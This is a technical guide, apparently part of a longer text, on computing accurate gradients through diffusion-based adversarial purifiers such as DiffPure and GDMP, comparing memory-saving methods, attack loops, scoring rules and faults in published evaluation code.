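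5. **Compare recovered states with stored ones.** Keep every state from the denoising pass, which for CIFAR-10 takes only a couple of megabytes in double precision, and record how far the gradient pass strays from them at each step. Then run the gradient pass again on the stored states. If the gradient improves markedly, reconstruction error was to blame. If it hardly changes, look at where in each interval the code evaluates the Jacobian, or for a bug.

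A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically captures less than 2% of the gradient's length, so agreement in one such direction is weak evidence, and it is safer to test a dozen in step 3. The most informative direction is the one PGD would take, $v=\mathrm{sgn}(g)$, along which the slope should equal the sum of the absolute entries of $g$. If the measured slope is much smaller, the attack raises the loss more slowly than the computed gradient implies, and if it is negative, a small step would lower the loss.

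The equation $dx/dt=-x^3$ is an example of how to interpret step 5. With two steps of 0.05, the adjoint method gives a gradient of 0.759 with recovered states and 0.758 with stored states, while the solver gradient is 0.735. Almost all of the error comes from evaluating the slope at the wrong end of each interval, so storing the states would not be enough to correct it. The code would also have to differentiate the steps that the sampler took. Du and colleagues do this by storing the states and the noise and recomputing each step.

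No source gives a threshold for these measurements. A gradient computed by differentiating the sampler's own steps should agree with finite differences to many digits in double precision, except near kinks. With the adjoint method, the tester has to judge whether the remaining error is small enough, and should publish the measured agreement alongside the robust accuracy.

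## Choosing a gradient method for the memory available

Someone testing a purifier like DiffPure can usually avoid the adjoint method's errors. Several other methods also avoid storing the activations of every network call, and some of them return the exact solver gradient. The methods differ in what they store, what they recompute, and which program's gradient they return.

### What fills the memory

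*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) measured how much memory ordinary backpropagation needs for short samplers. With 16 CIFAR-10 images in a batch, it used 14.5 GB for five steps, 23.7 GB for ten and 38.8 GB for twenty. Thirty steps did not fit on a 49 GB card. Each additional step took 1.6 GB on average, or about 0.1 GB per image. At that rate, a sampler with 100 steps, as in DiffPure, would need about 170 GB for the same 16 images.

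Larger photographs need far more memory. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) computed DiffPure's gradients while holding the activations of only one step at a time. On a 40 GB card they could process at most eight noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph at once, so one network call takes at most 5 GB per copy, and probably more than 2 GB because sixteen copies did not fit. Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure's 150 steps on ImageNet would therefore need somewhere between 300 and 750 GB for a single copy.

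Each state for a 256 × 256 colour photograph consists of 196,608 numbers, which take 0.79 MB in 32-bit precision. All 150 states together take 118 MB, a small fraction of the memory used by the activations of one call.

The adjoint method discards both the activations and the states. Discarding the activations saves hundreds of gigabytes. Discarding the states saves only another 118 MB and causes the reconstruction error.

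### Recomputing one step at a time

The obvious alternative is to keep the states and discard only the activations. The gradient pass then takes each stored state, repeats the one sampler step that started from it, and backpropagates through that step alone. In pseudocode, with `step` standing for the sampler's own code:

```
# Denoising pass, gradient recording off
x = sqrt(alpha(t*)) * image + sqrt(1 - alpha(t*)) * eps
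for k = N, N-1, ..., 1:
    states[k] = x
    x = step(x, k, noise(seed, k))

# Classifier, gradient recording on
loss = L(classifier(x), label)
a = gradient of loss with respect to x

# Gradient pass
for k = 1, 2, ..., N:
    x = states[k]
    y = step(x, k, noise(seed, k))     # recording on
    a = gradient of sum(y * a) with respect to x, holding a fixed
    delete the recorded activations

return sqrt(alpha(t*)) * a
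```

The line with the sum computes the vector-Jacobian product. Software libraries differentiate a single number most easily, so the program multiplies each entry of `y` by the matching entry of `a`, sums the products, and differentiates the total.

This gives the solver gradient up to rounding, because the program differentiates the same operations it ran. Du and colleagues compared their version with ordinary backpropagation and found that the two agreed to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$. Each recomputed `y` should equal the next stored state, which the program can check as it runs. Kassis and colleagues confirmed that they matched at every time step.

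Replaying the noise matters much less than it does for the adjoint method. In DiffPure, the stored state already contains all the earlier draws, and the new draw $z_k$ drops out of the step's derivative. A gradient pass with the wrong seed would therefore fail the check on `y` but still return the right gradient. Some other purifiers steer each step with a guidance term, which pulls the sampler towards the original image and may use random numbers of its own. For these, the program must reproduce the noise and add up the gradients that reach the image through the guidance term at every step.

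DiffGrad, the implementation by Kassis and colleagues, stores the states and regenerates the noise from a seed. Du and colleagues save both the states and the noise, and move them to the computer's main memory until the gradient pass. Memory use on the graphics card then stays constant, but total memory use still grows by one state and one noise draw per step. Du and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on cards with 12 GB.

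DiffAttack contains the same algorithm under another name. Kang and colleagues describe it as processing the sampler in segments, but in their pseudocode each segment is a single step. With 16 CIFAR-10 images, it used 2.8 GB of memory for five steps and 3.9 GB for 1,000. They also store the path of the noising process, because their attack adds a second term to the loss. This term rewards changes that push the sampler's states away from the noised images at the same time steps, and supplies gradients at intermediate steps as well as at the end.

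Du and colleagues argue that DiffAttack's gradient is not a true gradient. The segment algorithm is exact for any loss, including one with extra terms, so their objection concerns the loss and the released code. Du and colleagues report that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure, as do Kassis and colleagues. The adjoint method carries the gradient through the whole path, though inaccurately, so Du and colleagues are wrong to write that an adjoint attack can reach only the gradient at the final sampling state.

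One-step recomputation also needs no differential equation. Many purifiers use a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which defines the sampler directly as a list of steps. Kang and colleagues note that the adjoint method cannot handle such a discrete process. The purifier that Du and colleagues attacked most successfully uses a learned energy function instead of a diffusion model. It takes 1,500 steps of Langevin sampling, each of which moves the image slightly down the slope of that function and adds noise. A 16 GB card did not have enough memory for ordinary backpropagation through 1,000 of these steps, while one-step recomputation used the same amount of memory at every length they tried.

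### Why storing fewer states rarely helps

One-step recomputation is an extreme form of checkpointing, in which the program stores every state. The better-known schedules store fewer. Suppose the program divides $N$ steps into segments of $k$ steps and stores only the state at the start of each segment. In the gradient pass it reruns one segment at a time with recording on. If a state takes $S$ bytes and the activations of one step take $M$, the memory needed is

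$$\frac{N}{k}\,S + k\,M,$$

which is smallest when $k=\sqrt{NS/M}$.

When $S$ and $M$ are about equal, the best segment length is $\sqrt N$. This square-root schedule suits an ordinary deep network, where a layer's output is roughly as large as the values the layer has to keep for the gradient. A sampler step contains an entire network, so here $M$ is thousands of times larger than $S$. For the 256 × 256 photograph, with $M$ at 5 GB, the formula gives $k\approx 0.15$, so the program should use the shortest possible segment, which is one step. The square-root schedule would rerun 12 or 13 steps at a time and need up to 65 GB.

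The binomial schedule saves memory in another way. It always records just one step, but it stores only a few states and reuses their space. The program saves a state partway along the path, works through everything after it, and then frees that space for a state in the earlier part. To reach a state that it has not stored, it restarts from the nearest stored one before it. With room for $s$ states, and with at most $r$ unrecorded runs of any step, the program can handle

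$$\binom{s+r}{s}$$

steps. Eight stored states and three runs are enough for 165 steps, so they would cover DiffPure's 150.

This schedule saves very little memory here. The program stores 6 MB of states instead of 118 MB, but one network call's activations still take up to 5 GB, and the schedule adds about 245 network calls. It becomes useful only when the states no longer fit, and a program can delay this by moving them to main memory or disk.

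### How long a gradient takes

For each sampler step, one-step recomputation calls the network once in the denoising pass and again with recording on, then computes a vector-Jacobian product. The product takes about as long as one call if the program differentiates only with respect to the image, or about as long as two if it also computes gradients for the network's weights, as training code does. The total time is therefore equivalent to three or four calls per step, the same as for the adjoint method. Ordinary backpropagation takes the equivalent of two or three.

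Four times the purification time is a cautious estimate for an attack iteration. On an A100 graphics card, Kassis and colleagues purified one noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image in 5.3 seconds. A whole attack iteration, including the classifier and the gradient pass, took about 17 seconds, or 3.2 times as long. The ratio was 2.0 with 128 copies in a batch, and between 2.3 and 3.0 on ImageNet.

Measurements disagree on how much time recomputation adds to ordinary backpropagation. By the count, it should add between a third and a half. Kang and colleagues found almost no difference for a 20-step sampler, with 1.82 seconds against 1.80, while Du and colleagues found that recomputation doubled the time for the Langevin purifier. Neither result changes the choice, because ordinary backpropagation through the full-length sampler is impossible.

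The adjoint method was slower in the one direct comparison. Du and colleagues attacked the same defence on the same hardware, which took 18 minutes per image with one-step recomputation and 23 minutes with DiffPure's adjoint code. They add that a larger batch could speed the adjoint code up slightly. Part of the difference may come from the libraries, but there is no sign of a speed advantage that would make up for the adjoint method's less accurate gradient.

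Running the random copies in a batch saves more time than choosing between these two methods. Kassis and colleagues report the same 17 seconds per iteration for ten CIFAR-10 copies as for one, and 53 seconds for 128. Running those 128 one at a time would take 41 times as long. The gain is smaller on ImageNet because a single copy already keeps the graphics card busy. Eight copies took 75 seconds in a batch, compared with about 128 seconds one at a time.

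Once the program recomputes steps, a tester is more likely to run out of time than memory. At 75 seconds per iteration, an attack of 100 iterations takes two hours for one ImageNet photograph, and 500 photographs would occupy one card for six weeks, though stopping each attack as soon as it succeeds shortens this.

### Where the adjoint method still has a use

An adaptive solver sets its step sizes as it runs, so the number of steps is unknown in advance. One-step recomputation still works if the program also records the time and size of each accepted step, as Zhuang and colleagues did for neural ODEs, but this recording requires access to the solver's inner loop. The adjoint method needs only the final state and the equation, and its gradient pass can use different steps. It is more convenient when a library solver returns only the final state.

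Very long runs can also favour the adjoint method. A sampler with 10,000 steps would produce 7.9 GB of states for one 256 × 256 photograph, which still fits in ordinary main memory, but a million steps would produce 786 GB. The binomial schedule could still compute the exact gradient with 30 stored states and at most six unrecorded runs of each step, but it would take about twice as long as the adjoint method. Steps that short also reduce the adjoint method's errors, so it may be accurate enough.

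Large states are a reason to use the adjoint method only if the activations do not grow with them, and in a neural network they usually do. A photograph with four times as many pixels needs four times as much memory for each state, but also at least roughly four times as much for the activations of each call, so the states still use less memory than the activations. In simulations of fluids or weather, each step does only a little arithmetic at every grid point, so the states can take up most of the memory. Not storing them then helps much more than it does for an image purifier.

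None of this applies to DiffPure, which takes 100 or 150 fixed steps. Nie and colleagues solved a memory problem by using the adjoint method in 2022, but they could have solved it without approximating the gradient.

### Solvers that can run backwards exactly

A reversible solver recovers its earlier states without storing them and without error, apart from rounding. The reversible Heun method of Kidger and colleagues does this by carrying a second copy of the state. Write $x_n$ for the state, $u_n$ for its companion and $F$ for the drift, with time running upwards and no noise. The solver starts with $u_0=x_0$ and computes

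$$u_{n+1}=2x_n-u_n+hF(u_n),\qquad x_{n+1}=x_n+\tfrac h2\big[F(u_n)+F(u_{n+1})\big].$$

To go back, it first computes

$$u_n=2x_{n+1}-u_{n+1}-hF(u_{n+1}).$$

Substituting the two forward formulas into the right-hand side leaves exactly $u_n$, and the second forward formula then gives $x_n$. Noise adds matching terms to each line, so the gradient pass must reuse the same noise samples.

The method makes one network call per forward step, where the ordinary Heun and midpoint methods make two. Its published gradient pass is slower because it makes one call to step back and another to repeat the step with recording on, before it computes the vector-Jacobian product. The whole gradient takes the equivalent of four or five calls per step, although a careful programmer could reuse one of them. This extra computation has no benefit for a tester who has enough memory to store 118 MB of states.

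The more important objection to reversible Heun is that DiffPure runs Euler–Maruyama, a different solver with different outputs. An attacker who uses reversible Heun therefore gets the exact gradient of a pipeline that the defender does not run. The gradient is exact for the real defence only if the defender uses the same solver, and this also applies to newer reversible solvers made for diffusion models, such as those in *Rex*. A tester should find out which solver the deployed defence uses before describing any of these gradients as exact.

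Defenders also have a reason to hesitate over the solver of Kidger and colleagues, who acknowledge that it is not A-stable, meaning that its solution can grow even when the exact solution decays. For the decay equation $dx/dt=-\lambda x$, with step size $h$ and $a=h\lambda$, each step multiplies one combination of $x$ and $u$ by $\sqrt{1+a^2}-a$, which gives the desired decay, and another by $-(\sqrt{1+a^2}+a)$. The product of these factors is always −1, so the second combination grows at the same rate as the first shrinks.

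Starting at 1 with $a=0.5$, the solver ends at −0.375 after ten steps, whereas the exact value is 0.007. With steps a tenth as long, it also gets 0.007. DiffPure's sampler reaches values of $a$ near 0.5 only in its last few steps, and only in directions where photographs vary very little. Reversible Heun might therefore still work there, but it performs worst when differences shrink, and a purifier is designed to shrink them.

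### Differentiating a shorter sampler

The surrogate gradient, which Lee and Kim proposed for purifiers, shortens the sampler instead of changing how the program differentiates it. Kassis and colleagues describe a typical case, in which the attack uses steps of 0.01 where the defence uses 0.001. The noising step stays the same, but the sampler takes 10 steps instead of 100, so ordinary backpropagation can handle it. The attack uses this short sampler to compute the loss and its gradient. The tester then runs the finished adversarial image through the full sampler, which the defender would use.

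The result is the exact gradient of the short sampler. How close this is to the gradient of the full one depends on how strongly the sampler contracts. The one-dimensional Gaussian example gives an idea:

| Variance of clean data | Gradient of the 100-step sampler | Gradient of the 10-step sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.486 | 0.454 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.055 |

The short sampler's gradient is 7% too small in the first case and about a third too small in the second, which makes the purifier appear to remove fine patterns more thoroughly than it does. An attack that uses this gradient will put slightly too much weight on broad changes to the image, but the signs of the gradient's components are often still correct. In the two-pixel example from the earlier sections, the gradient at the original image is about (0.53, 0.33) with the short sampler and (0.61, 0.31) with the full one, so PGD would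 take the same step.

On ImageNet, shortening the sampler does not solve the memory problem by itself. Ordinary backpropagation through a 15-step version could still need up to 75 GB per copy. Recomputing the short sampler one step at a time can reduce this to about 5 GB at most.

The surrogate's main benefit is speed. Du and colleagues measured about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the full gradient. Kassis and colleagues consider this unimportant because an attacker has plenty of time to prepare adversarial images in advance. That may be true for an attacker with one target, but a tester has hundreds of images to attack and a fixed budget. Du and colleagues needed nine days for a single experiment on DiffPure with 510 images. Both groups found the surrogate somewhat weaker than full gradients against the same defence, so a tester who relies on it should use the time saved to run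 more iterations or more random copies.

The stand-in can also be a different purifier, rather than a shortened version of the same one. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised adversarial images against one purifier that uses DDIM, a fast diffusion sampler. At a budget of 4/255, the images succeeded in 80.4% of cases on average against eight other purifiers, including filters, compression and diffusion models. All the purifiers were in front of the same classifier, which makes transfer easier. The paper lists nine of eleven diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, as likely to run out of memory when differentiated, but one-step recomputation can avoid this, at least for DiffPure.

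### Why BPDA fails against diffusion purifiers

BPDA with the identity needs almost no memory because it never differentiates the sampler. The approximation is good if any small change to the purifier's input appears almost unaltered in its output.

The derivative of a mild filter is close to the identity. For example, suppose a filter replaces each pixel in a row with 0.8 times itself plus 0.1 times each of its two neighbours. A change that brightens all pixels equally passes through in full. A change that alternates between neighbouring pixels, which this filter weakens most, still passes through at 60% of its size. Using the identity as the derivative therefore gets the direction of the gradient roughly right for every pattern in between. The identity is also convenient for JPEG compression, which has no useful derivative because it rounds numbers.

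A diffusion purifier treats patterns far more unequally. In the Gaussian example, DiffPure's stochastic sampler passes on 46% of a change to a broad pattern, along which clean images have a standard deviation of 0.32, but less than 0.1% of a change to a finer pattern, where the standard deviation is 0.01. The identity gives both the same weight, so it overweights the finer pattern about 500 times relative to the broader one. PGD then uses up its small budget on changes that the sampler removes before they reach the classifier. The approximation is probably even worse on real photographs, because a trained network also mixes pixels in ways that depend on the picture.

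Experiments support this explanation. Du and colleagues found that BPDA hardly weakened diffusion purifiers, even with 20 random copies per step, whereas full gradients broke the same purifiers much more often. Wang and colleagues also class BPDA as ineffective against this kind of purifier, and report that attacks optimised on weak purifiers transfer poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. The identity is the weakest possible purifier, so one would expect it to be a poor stand-in.

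Wang and colleagues devised adversarial sensitivity maps to compare defences that have no usable gradient. The maps show and measure how far different defences are weak in the same directions. They found aligned sensitivities among defences of the same family. This suggests that BPDA might work better on a purifier that really cannot be differentiated if it used the Jacobian of another diffusion purifier instead of the identity.

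Sometimes the identity is the exact derivative and is still of little help. Each step of the Langevin purifier computes

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U\big(x^{(k)}\big)+\eta z_k,$$

where $U$ is the energy network and $\eta$ the step size. The Jacobian of this step is $I-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U$. The original network used Leaky ReLU activations, whose graph consists of two straight lines. $U$ is then made of flat pieces and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix. As Du and colleagues point out, the full gradient and BPDA coincide for such a network. The purifier does respond to changes in the image, but only when they move it across an edge between two pieces, and derivatives contain no information about that.

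Du and colleagues therefore trained a second energy network with a smooth activation function, and full gradients were far more effective against it than BPDA. This finding applies only to the retrained purifier, because they report only BPDA attacks on the original. DiffPure's score network uses a smooth activation function, SiLU, so it does not have this problem.

### Matching the method to the hardware

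The table compares the methods for one noisy copy of a 256 × 256 photograph and a sampler with 150 steps. It uses the upper figure of 5 GB for the activations of one call and counts a vector-Jacobian product as two calls. The memory column leaves out the networks' weights and the classifier.

| Method | Kept for the gradient pass | Memory | Computation, in network calls | Gradient obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
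| Ordinary backpropagation | activations of all steps | 750 GB | 450 | solver gradient |
| Square-root checkpointing | 12 states, activations of up to 13 steps | 65 GB | 600 | solver gradient |
| Binomial checkpointing | 8 states, activations of one step | 5 GB | 845 | solver gradient |
| One-step recomputation (DiffGrad, MEFA, DiffAttack's segments) | 150 states, activations of one step | 5.1 GB | 600 | solver gradient |
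| Adjoint method | final state, activations of one step | 5 GB | 600 | approximation to the continuous gradient |
| Reversible Heun | final state and companion, activations of one step | 5 GB | 750 | exact, for a sampler that runs reversible Heun |
| Surrogate with 15 steps | activations of 15 steps | 75 GB | 45 | exact, for the 15-step sampler |
| The same surrogate, recomputed step by step | 15 states, activations of one step | 5 GB | 60 | exact, for the 15-step sampler |
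| BPDA with the identity | nothing from the sampler | close to 0 | 150 | gradient at the purified image |

If the GPU can hold the activations of one call, one-step recomputation should be the default. Extra memory is best used for more random copies per batch. A tester who is short of time can try out losses and step sizes with the surrogate, then switch to the full gradient, starting from the surrogate's adversarial images.

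If even one network call does not fit in memory, the program can use checkpointing inside the network. The square-root schedule works well here because a layer's output and its activations have similar sizes. In a network of 100 equal layers, the program would store the output of every tenth layer and recompute ten layers at a time. It would hold about 20 layers' worth of values instead of 100, but the recomputation would add one more call per sampler step. The memory saving would be smaller in practice because score networks have layers of very different sizes and connections that skip over many layers.

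Some pipelines are too long even for this. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted to alter portraits so that they couldn't be used to fine-tune an image generator, even after purification. The full gradient would have had to pass through the purifier and then the fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, a much larger model, which they judged too computationally demanding. Instead, they attacked the purifier's noise-predicting network at one randomly chosen time per iteration. This requires the activations of only one or two network calls, but the gradient is for a substitute goal, disturbing single denoising steps, and doesn't capture how errors build up or cancel along the path. Maximising the network's training loss alone had little visible effect on the purified pictures, and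 they had to add two terms to the loss to produce a lasting effect. One-step recomputation would have reduced memory use to a manageable level for the purifier's part of the chain, but not for the fine-tuning that follows.

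## Running the attack and testing whether it is working

An accurate gradient improves a single update of the attacked image, but measuring robust accuracy takes hundreds of updates and several choices that can change the result by tens of percentage points. The most important choice is the scoring rule, which the tester should choose before running anything.

### Choosing what counts as a success

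DiffPure gives a different output on every run, so an attacked image fools it only with some probability $p$. Three scoring rules are in use:

- **Single purification.** The tester purifies the finished image once and checks the label.
- **Worst of $N$.** The attack succeeds if any of $N$ purifications leads to a wrong label.
- **Majority vote.** The defender classifies $N$ purified copies and returns the most frequent label, which the attacker has to change.

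With independent runs, the attack succeeds with probability $p$ under the first rule and $1-(1-p)^N$ under the second. Under majority vote it needs more than half of the copies to fail, if all wrong answers count as one label. For $N=11$, an odd number that avoids ties, the probabilities are:

| One purification | Worst of 11 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 69% | 0.03% |
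| 40% | 99.6% | 25% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 75% |

The right rule depends on how the defence is deployed. Kassis and colleagues argue that someone who sends spam or phishing pages can submit the same image as often as they like, so a single failure of the defence is enough. A login system might block the attacker after about ten attempts, which limits $N$. Majority vote applies to a different defence, which purifies several copies of each image and takes longer to run. On an A100 graphics card, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128.

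Kassis and colleagues measured how much the rule matters for DiffPure and GDMP, a purifier that also pulls each sampler step back towards the input image. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images and the usual budget of 8/255.

| Robust accuracy | One copy | Worst of 10 | Worst of 128 | Majority of 10 | Majority of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 35.16% | 17.19% | 17.58% | 39.45% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 8.59% | 7.03% | 5.47% | 16.80% | 32.81% |

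The attacks with 128 copies also averaged their gradients over 128 runs instead of ten, so the columns differ in both the scoring and the gradient averaging. Even with the better gradient, the majority vote of 128 copies was harder to beat than a majority vote of ten.

Worst of $N$ is a flawed measure of the attack because it also counts mistakes the defence makes without any attack. Kassis and colleagues check all $N$ copies at every update, for up to 100 updates, and stop at the first success, which allows up to 1,000 purifications with ten copies. Over that many, an image that DiffPure gets wrong 1% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once, even if the attacker changed nothing. They compute clean accuracy from one purification per image, so their clean and attacked figures under this rule are not directly comparable. A tester can fix this by purifying each unattacked image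 as many times as the attacked one and scoring it by the same rule.

Stopping at the first success also favours the attacker under majority vote. If each copy is misclassified 40% of the time, more than half of ten copies will be misclassified together in about one check in six, so this will almost certainly happen at least once in 100 checks. The defence would still classify the finished image correctly in most later votes. Scoring the image again on noise not used in the attack corrects for this.

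The rule also affects clean accuracy. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers in front of an AI agent that reads photographs and web pages. On questions about text in photographs, one purifier reduced clean accuracy by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four separate purifications, but by 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20.

### The attack loop

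For a purifier like DiffPure, the whole evaluation runs as follows:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Write down the budget, what the attacker knows, the test images and the scoring rule.
2. **Choose a loss and a step size.** Lee and Kim use a step of 0.007. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.8/255, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget in four or five updates.
3. **Draw new noise.** Pick a new seed for each of the purification runs in this update. If the attack kept the seeds of earlier updates, it would adapt to a fixed set of draws that the defender will never make.
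4. **Average the gradients.** Compute the loss gradient for every run and take the mean (this is EOT).
5. **Update the image.** Take one PGD step with the averaged gradient, then repeat from step 3.
6. **Rescore.** Purify the finished image with new noise and apply the scoring rule from step 1.

Lee and Kim make 200 updates on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs per update, but only 20 updates on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues start with a step size of an eighth of the budget and halve it after 40 updates. Smaller steps towards the end help because noise from the last few updates would otherwise remain in the finished image.

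The choice of loss affects how much each run contributes to the average gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the true label's score has size $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives that label. A run that already fools the classifier, with $p_y=0.01$, counts 99 times as much as one with $p_y=0.99$, so the average mostly reflects runs where the attack already succeeds. This does little harm under worst of $N$, where fooling the classifier once is enough, but an attack on a majority vote must succeed on other runs too. A margin loss, the true label's score minus the highest other score, weights all runs equally. Kassis and colleagues use one in their own attack, partly to keep the gradient from vanishing when the classifier is very confident.

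Lee and Kim recommend plain PGD with EOT over AutoAttack. In their tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% under PGD and 63.60% under AutoAttack, but the comparison is uneven because PGD made 200 updates and AutoAttack 100. AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD also shortens its steps when the loss stops improving, and when the loss is noisy, a single value that is high by chance can trigger this too early. Kassis and colleagues reached 48.05% with ten AutoAttack updates, each averaged over 128 runs. That suggests AutoAttack can work against a randomised purifier if the averages are accurate enough.

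### How many runs to average

The error of a gradient averaged over $N$ runs shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, but PGD uses only the sign of each entry. For one pixel, let $r$ be the absolute value of the true gradient entry divided by that entry's standard deviation across runs. If the errors are roughly normal, the averaged entry has the correct sign with probability $\Phi(r\sqrt N)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

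| | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pixel, $r=0.1$ | 54% | 62% | 67% | 87% |
| Stronger pixel, $r=0.3$ | 62% | 83% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Kassis and colleagues measured the spread on one CIFAR-10 image. For each $N$ they computed the averaged gradient 20 times, measured the distance from each result to the one farthest from it, and averaged those distances. The spread fell steeply at first and levelled off at around 64 runs, as theory predicts. Going from 10 runs to 64 should cut the error by a factor of 2.5, and going from 64 to 128 should cut it by a further factor of only 1.4. They recommend ten runs as a practical default for CIFAR-10 and 64 to 128 when accuracy matters most. For ImageNet they used 16, in two batches of eight.

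Most studies use 10 to 20 runs, and there is evidence that this is enough if the attack makes many updates. *ADBM* reports 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure after 200 updates with 20 runs each. With 40 runs per update, accuracy was 45.64%, and with 400 updates it was 46.16%. Both changes are much smaller than the spread between repeated attacks, which was over one percentage point.

The signs in the table show why such a noisy gradient can be good enough. With 20 runs, the weak pixel moves the right way in 67% of updates, so it gains about a third of a step per update on average. At Lee and Kim's step size, it crosses the whole allowed range in about 26 updates. After that, if its true gradient stays the same, it spends about 97% of the time on the correct side of its original value. Many noisy updates can therefore have the same effect as fewer accurate ones. An attack with only ten or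 twenty updates is too short for this and needs more runs per update.

A tester can estimate the noise from gradients already at hand. Split the runs into two halves, average each, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. In high dimensions it is close to

$$\frac{1}{1+q},$$

where $q$ is the noise in one half's average, measured as squared length relative to the true gradient. If two averages of ten runs have a similarity of 0.2, then $q=4$. The average of all 20 runs has half that noise, and its similarity to the true gradient is $1/\sqrt{1+2}\approx 0.58$. With 128 runs it would be about 0.87. (None of this reveals a systematic error, which is the same in both halves.)

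### What the attack costs

Two hundred updates with 20 runs each and 100 sampler steps per run come to

$$200\times20\times100 = 400{,}000$$

sampler steps for one CIFAR-10 image. One-step recomputation takes the equivalent of up to four network calls per step. That makes about 1.6 million forward evaluations per image, and over 800 million for the 512 images that DiffPure's evaluators usually test.

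Batching makes this feasible. The 512 images with 20 copies each fill 80 batches of 128. At the 53 seconds per batch that Kassis and colleagues measured, 200 updates would take

$$80\times200\times53\ \text{seconds}\approx 9.8\ \text{days}$$

on one card. Lee and Kim report almost ten days for an experiment with just 30 network calls per run, using ordinary backpropagation. If each batch contains copies of only one image, the program can move on as soon as that image fails, which saves time on easy images. The saving disappears if a batch has to wait for its slowest image.

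A smaller test set takes less compute but gives a less precise estimate. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for 512 images and 6 points for 256. The spread of ±1.44 in Lee and Kim's figure for DiffPure covers only the variation over five runs on a fixed set of 512 images, not the uncertainty from the choice of images.

### Faults in published gradient code

One-step recomputation is simple in principle, but Kassis and colleagues found errors in every earlier implementation they examined. They measured the effect of each error on a single CIFAR-10 image, mostly as relative error, which is the length of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients divided by the length of the correct one. A relative error of 100% could come from a gradient that points the wrong way, or from one that points the right way but is far too short. The second would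 not harm a PGD attack, because PGD ignores the gradient's length. Cosine similarity or sign agreement would have distinguished the two cases.

Evaluators have averaged gradients over too few random runs because standard attack code purifies the random copies one after another, which makes large averages slow. When the average is too small, two gradients computed for the same image with different seeds disagree. Kassis and colleagues fix the problem by purifying all the copies in one batch.

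The solver library torchsde converts the starting time to a PyTorch tensor and repeatedly subtracts the step size from it. If the gradient code tracks time in ordinary Python numbers, it rounds differently, so the forward and backward passes call the score network at slightly different times. The relative error in the gradient exceeded 90% for samplers starting at $t^*=0.03$ or above and reached 100% at $t^*=0.1$, the value DiffPure uses.

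That is surprisingly large, because after 100 steps the two clocks should differ by less than a millionth, which would hardly affect a smooth network. Kassis and colleagues say that the discrepancies accumulate, but some threshold probably amplifies them too. For instance, code that converts a time to a whole-number index by rounding down would turn 98.99999 into 98 and 99.00001 into 99. Whatever the cause, a tester can detect the fault by logging the times in both passes, or by checking that each recomputed state equals the stored one. Using the same time objects in both passes fixes it.

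**Failing to reproduce the noise in the gradient pass** is harmless in DiffPure if the program has stored the states, but not with the adjoint method, which needs the same noise to retrace the path. It also matters if a purifier's network sets the strength of the noise from the current image, because the derivative of the noise term then contains the random draw.

Guided purifiers can go either way. GDMP compares the current state $x_t$ with a noised copy of the input, $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 it measures their squared distance, whose gradient with respect to $x_t$ is

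$$2\big(x_t-\sqrt{\alpha}\,x-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The draw $\varepsilon$ is a separate term here, so differentiating once more removes it, and a wrong draw does not affect the gradient. On ImageNet, GDMP instead uses a structural similarity score, which is not quadratic. Its second derivatives depend on $\varepsilon$, so the gradient pass needs the original draw. It is safest to save the seeds and replay every draw.

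Even without random draws, the two passes may differ slightly, because the graphics card's software can use different convolution routines for the same calculation. In DiffPure this caused a relative error of 0.007%, which fell to exactly zero when Kassis and colleagues made the software deterministic.

**Gradients through the guidance can go missing.** In a guided purifier, the input image is the sampler's starting point and also enters every step through the guidance term. Basic recomputation tracks only the effect of the starting point. The guidance is often itself a gradient, and automatic differentiation does not normally keep the information needed to differentiate it again. The program then treats the guidance as a constant and reports no error.

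For GDMP the relative error grew with the length of the run and passed 10,000 (a ratio, not a percentage) at the full 36 steps, so the faulty gradient must have been about ten thousand times longer than the correct one. Kassis and colleagues call such a gradient essentially meaningless for an attack. But they also report that Lee and Kim's attack lacked the guidance gradients, and it still reduced GDMP's robust accuracy to about 24%, compared with 19.53% for Kassis and colleagues' attack under single purification. The gradient's direction therefore cannot have been useless in that case. To fix the fault, the program has to keep the guidance differentiable and include its gradients at every step. Comparing the result with finite differences of the whole defence will show whether a gradient path is still missing.

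A surrogate gradient requires running the same shortened sampler in both passes. The code for DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, instead ran the denoising pass with steps of 0.01 and the gradient pass with steps of 0.02, starting from states stored in the denoising pass. The computed gradient therefore matched neither sampler, and its relative error was about 100%. The fault is easy to detect because a step of 0.02 from one stored state does not reach the state stored two places later. DiffHammer's apparent advantage over standard attacks largely disappeared when Kassis and colleagues ran both with correct gradients.

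### A purifier whose input is only a guide

The most extreme case of missing guidance gradients is MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024. Its sampler starts from pure noise rather than a noised copy of the input, and the input image affects the result only by guiding the steps. This is meant to keep the image's content without the attacker's changes.

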